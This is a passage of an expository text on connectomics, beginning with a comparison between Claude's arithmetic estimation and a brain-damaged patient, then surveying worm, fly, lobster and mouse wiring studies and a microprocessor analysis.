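The critics are right about what existing comparisons establish, but their objection is weaker against a particular mechanism found inside a model, because that can suggest an experiment on people. If the brain, like Claude, estimates a sum separately from working it out exactly, then damage should sometimes destroy one ability and spare the other. In 1991, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described such a patient. After severe damage to the left side of his brain, he could not tell that 2 + 2 = 5 is wrong, but he rejected 2 + 2 = 9 at once. He had apparently kept a sense of roughly how large a sum should be. This supports a separate route for estimation in people, though it doesn't show that their neurons estimate in the way Claude's do, or that people work out the last digit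 separately.

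## Complete wiring diagrams: testing the demand for detail

Researchers have a language model's complete wiring before they begin studying it, but to get an animal's, someone must first trace every connection under a microscope. Von Neumann wanted a similarly complete description of a bacteriophage in 1946, when he proposed locating every part of one. In the 1960s Sydney Brenner, a South African biologist who had used bacteria and their viruses to study how genes carry information, looked for an animal whose whole nervous system he could map. Emmons (2015) recounts in *The beginning of connectomics* that Brenner thought the fruit fly, with about 100,000 neurons, too complex and chose *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm one millimetre long.

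*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) maps the worm's 302 neurons, which the team sorted into 118 classes. It records about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 synapses onto muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to another. The team cut worms into slices 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices through an electron microscope, and traced each fibre by hand through about 8,000 prints. The work took fifteen years, partly because Brenner's room-sized computer had too little memory to help. Biologists now call such a map a connectome.

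The map combines parts of several worms, which was possible because their wiring was so similar. Brenner liked to tell sceptics, "There are no other wires, we know all the wires!" When biologists later made the neurons of living worms glow, they found only one tracing error in the map.

### Crawling, touch and the nerve ring

The map was most useful in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. The shapes and connections of the motor neurons there suggested how the worm crawls. One set drives it forwards and another backwards, a third inhibits muscles to reinforce the bends of the body, and a group of command neurons controls which set is active. White and two colleagues confirmed this by killing one class of neurons at a time with a laser.

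Two of these researchers, Martin Chalfie and John Sulston, also traced a whole circuit for touch. They suspected that a set of neurons just under the skin sensed touch. When they killed these neurons with the laser, the worm no longer reacted to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. The touch neurons in the tail connect to the circuit for moving forwards and those in the head to the circuit for moving backwards, so the worm moves away from whatever touches it.

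In these cases the wiring came close to being the explanation, as von Neumann had hoped. But an electron micrograph doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and ten connections of unknown sign allow 1,024 different circuits. Physiologists determined these signs for the motor neurons by studying *Ascaris*, a pig parasite with matching neurons. It is a hundred times as long as Brenner's worm, so they could record from it with electrodes.

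Most of the worm's behaviour, including finding food and avoiding danger, depends on a ring of neurons around its throat, and the map explained much less of this behaviour. The ring's neurons have so many cross-connections that a signal could get from almost any of them to almost any other in a few steps, and no separate circuits stood out. The behaviour is also harder to predict than a reaction to touch. A worm looking for food alternates between straight runs and turns. It turns less often while conditions are improving, but exactly when it turns seems random.

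### Signals without wires

White and colleagues had warned in 1986 that their map would miss some signals. Some neurons release peptides, short chains of amino acids that can act on cells some distance away, and a micrograph doesn't show where the peptides go.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared the wiring with measured signals in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. They held 113 of these worms still and activated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording from the others. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many pairs with a direct connection on the map failed this test, and some passed a separate test for having no functional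 connection.

Counting the synapses between two neurons can't predict these responses, because a signal can also travel through other neurons. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from the genes active in the neurons. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the overall fit was poor. R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, fell below 0, meaning that assuming the same average response for every pair would have worked better. The researchers then used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every connection on the map, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor.

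The clearest evidence for signals outside the synapses came from a neuron called RID. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, none directly to the neurons URX, ADL and AWB, but all three responded strongly when the researchers activated RID. In mutant worms that can't release peptides in the usual way, these responses shrank or disappeared. The three neurons also have receptors for peptides that RID produces. The researchers searched all the pairs and found 53 that seem to communicate only outside synapses, with signals that travelled about as fast as the others.

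These peptide signals support Paul Weiss's doubt that a complete diagram of the connections would be enough. However, Weiss thought that chemistry opens and closes existing connections, while here it carries signals where no connection exists. Extra formal neurons could represent the peptides, but only after the experiment had shown where to put them.

Peptides explain only part of the mismatch, since the fit was still poor in the mutants. The simulation may have used the wrong speed or strength for the neurons' responses. The engineered worms also crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less, so their signals may not be entirely normal. Still, the measured atlas was better than the wiring at predicting which neurons are active together when nobody stimulates them.

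Modellers have started to compare their simulations with the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates its model neurons one at a time to produce a similar map of responses. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* groups neurons that synchronise in a simulation. These groups differ from those other researchers have found in the atlas, which includes the effects of peptides that the simulation leaves out.

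### Simple units on a fly's wiring

By 2024 software could do most of the work of tracing neurons through micrographs, and the fruit fly's brain was no longer too complex to map. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of an adult female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Researchers and volunteers around the world corrected the software's mistakes.

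In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tested how much this wiring can predict when the neurons are very simple. They simulated 127,400 neurons, all of which follow the same two equations:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the input still acting on it. The constant *T*, 20 milliseconds, determines how quickly the voltage fades, and *τ*, 5 milliseconds, determines how quickly the input fades. An impulse reaches the next neuron after 1.8 milliseconds. It adds 0.275 millivolts to *g* for each synapse between the two cells, or subtracts as much if the first neuron is inhibitory. When *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest, and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. With these values,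 about 160 synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

This unit closely resembles the formal neuron. The main differences are that it retains its inputs for a few milliseconds and that inhibition subtracts from excitation instead of blocking it outright.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part of the tube. When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 shuffled brains. The 1943 theorems guarantee that some net of simple units can link sugar to feeding. The simulations show that this particular net does so, while most nets with the same units and mixture of strengths do not.

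The next table compares some of the model's predictions with experiments on real flies.

| Prediction | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron responds to sugar | 10 classes known to do so | 10 |
| Activating the neuron is enough to make MN9 fire | the same 10 classes, all known to extend the proboscis | 8 |
| Silencing the neuron weakens the response to sugar | 5 classes known to have this effect | 3 |
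| Activating the neuron does, or does not, lift the proboscis | 106 cell types | 101 |
| Silencing the neuron weakens the response to water | 6 neurons | 5 |
| Silencing the neuron does not weaken the response to water | 5 neurons | 4 |

Of the model's 164 tested predictions, 91 per cent were correct. That figure somewhat overstates how well the model did. In one experiment, only 14 of the 106 cell types lifted the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right for about 87 per cent of them. Without this experiment, the model's success rate was 84 per cent. Still, the model predicted that 11 of the types would lift the proboscis, and ten of them did, whereas 11 types picked at random would have included one or two that did.

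Nobody would have made the most convincing predictions by looking at the map. Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, but not when the sugar is strong, and experiments confirmed both parts. In the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite the cell, though anyone counting synapses would expect both to, and recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons hold back the second group, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

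Some of the model's failures are informative too. A neuron called Phantom triggers proboscis extension in real flies but not in the model. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which lets neurons further along fire. This has no effect in the model, where every neuron is silent until something excites it. The model also failed to predict the importance of a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to produce peptides, flies behaved as they do when Usnea is silent, so here too the wiring diagram probably leaves out a chemical signal.

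Units only slightly more complicated than those of 1943 were therefore enough for much of these two circuits, once they had the right wiring. Most of the predictions did not depend on what a single dendrite can compute. But the model did need other facts about cells, including estimates of which transmitter each neuron releases, which determined whether the neuron was excitatory or inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues also knew from earlier experiments which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis. Otherwise, they would not have known which neurons to stimulate or where to look for the result.

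The fly and worm results seem to conflict partly because the two studies tested different things. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron responds or matters at all in circuits with known inputs and outputs, and they did not expect the model to get firing rates right. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly each neuron in the worm's head affects every other. The animals also differ, since most worm neurons seem to signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of all-or-none impulses. Randi and colleagues suggest that peptides may work especially well in such a small animal because they don't have far to spread.

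### One fly or all flies?

Lashley had objected in 1948 that brains vary too much for exact nets. Schlegel and colleagues, in *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, compared the 2024 map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Connections of more than ten synapses, or more than one per cent of a neuron's input, were nearly always present in both. The exact number of synapses in a connection varied a surprising amount, even between the two halves of one brain. The most common type of cell in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and memory, was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other. Lashley was partly right, but the strong connections are stable enough for one fly's map to be useful for studying others.

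The female map also stops at the neck. Many behaviours depend on neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which is one reason Shiu and colleagues chose feeding. In September 2026 several organisations announced a map of a male that includes both parts. Januszewski and Jain (2026), writing for Google in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, credit it to the Janelia research campus, Google and partners. WebWire's copy of *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, an announcement by the British public research funder UKRI, gives the number of neurons as 166,700 and says that scientists expect "unprecedented insights" into behaviour. That is a forecast, not yet a result like those of 2024. But with the nerve cord included, modellers should be able to follow signals to the neurons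 that move the legs and wings.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties, and warned that their model might be poor at precise timing. Work on lobsters shows why that could matter. A small cluster of neurons controls the muscles of a lobster's stomach. In one of the cluster's rhythms, three groups, called PD, LP and PY, fire in turn, and the sequence repeats about every one and a half seconds.

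In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with one neuron for each group and seven synapses. Their neurons were much more realistic than formal ones, with eight kinds of electric current flowing through the cell membrane. They used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. Four of the synapses could have five strengths and the other three could have six, including zero. That gives:

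5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

The researchers simulated all of them. About 20 per cent produced three bursts in the right order, and 452,516, or 2.2 per cent, also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on fifteen measures of timing. The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength the researchers had tried. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak or absent. Physiologists had already found this synapse to be weak in real animals.

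So a lobster's rhythm reveals little about the strengths of most of its synapses. Inferring the rhythm from the synapses is a worse problem for anyone who relies on a connectome. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapses but different neurons. One produces the right sequence, another produces the wrong order, and in a third, one neuron fires continuously while the other two are silent. These circuits would look the same even on a map that gave the exact strength of every synapse. Predicting a circuit's rhythm requires studying the cells themselves, as von Neumann said in 1946.

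Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether real circuits are built from such varied parts. A circuit that works in a computer may not occur in any lobster, and Prinz and colleagues accepted that fewer model circuits would pass if they also had to respond correctly to the chemicals that alter the rhythm in the animal. But physiologists have measured severalfold differences between animals in the currents of the same neuron, so some of the variety is real. More recent simulations, in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also suggest that the parts can vary widely. The simulated circuits all fired in the same order, yet seven of their fifteen parameters covered more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

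Experimenters can often expose such hidden differences by disturbing a circuit, as with the two exclusive-OR nets. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network that has a steady rhythm. The resulting shift in timing can reveal the strengths of individual connections.

This variety also makes it risky to combine measurements from several animals. Suppose a rhythm requires two strengths whose product is 12. One lobster might have 2 and 6, and another 6 and 2. Averaging them gives 4 and 4, whose product is 16, so the rhythm would fail. For a circuit like this, we would also need to know which combinations of parts work.

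### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

For *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) recorded neural activity in a cubic millimetre of cortex while a mouse watched videos, then sliced the same tissue and reconstructed its wiring. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports recorded responses for more than 70,000 excitatory neurons, detailed structures for about 60,000, and 500 million synapses. The tissue is well under one per cent of the mouse's brain but has roughly nine times as many synapses as the whole female fly brain.

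With both kinds of data, researchers can study how wiring relates to activity. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) reported in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* that neurons that respond to similar features are more likely to connect to each other. A theorem about possible nets could not have established this fact about cortex. But the finding describes a tendency across many neurons, and does not explain how the mouse recognises anything.

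The foundation model is an artificial network that learned to predict the recorded responses from the videos, without copying the cortex's wiring. It also predicts responses to new kinds of images well, which makes it useful for describing what each neuron responds to, but it doesn't explain how the cortex produces those responses.

Nobody can repeat the fly experiment in this piece of tissue, because many of its inputs come from outside and its signals leave before reaching a muscle. A map of the whole mouse brain would solve that problem. But *In Silico: Where Next?* argues that models based on the map could still be severely limited without information about ion channels, gap junctions and the chemicals that change how neurons respond. The worm and the lobster give good reasons to take this warning seriously.

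### A processor with every transistor known

Suppose researchers had all this information and could simulate a nervous system perfectly. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines a machine for which this is already possible, the MOS 6502. This 1970s chip ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect. A simulation based on this wiring is accurate enough to run the original games.

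Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour, and studied the chip with standard neuroscience methods. First they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Those 385 do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game needs when it starts and another does not, so it would be careless to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

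Other methods were no more successful. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although those transistors were not directly related to brightness. Different areas of the chip had their own rhythms, as areas of the brain do, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. The chip needs both to work, but finding them did not explain how it processes information.

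This is partly the difficulty that universal machines posed for von Neumann's remedy. A barrel rolls down a ramp in Donkey Kong because of the program, which no map of the transistors contains. Brains are not known to store programs this way, but they do store what an animal has learned, and a map has to include the changes that learning makes to explain what the animal does.

Jonas and Kording's simulation depended on a wiring diagram, so they did not conclude that such diagrams are useless. They also warned against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. They had studied only the start of each game, which uses a narrow range of the chip's abilities, and they thought removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

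In the fly, Shiu and colleagues also silenced parts of the circuit one at a time, but with a known taste as the input and a single motor neuron, MN9, as the output. They found 14 neurons that respond to sugar, can make MN9 fire, and weaken its response when silenced. They could interpret this result because they already knew what the circuit was for.

The same may be true of the chip. Its arithmetic unit contains binary adders that do the same job as the one von Neumann drew with formal neurons in 1945. Jonas and Kording suggested that someone who understood binary numbers and could control the inputs to one part of the chip might be able to find an adder by looking for one.
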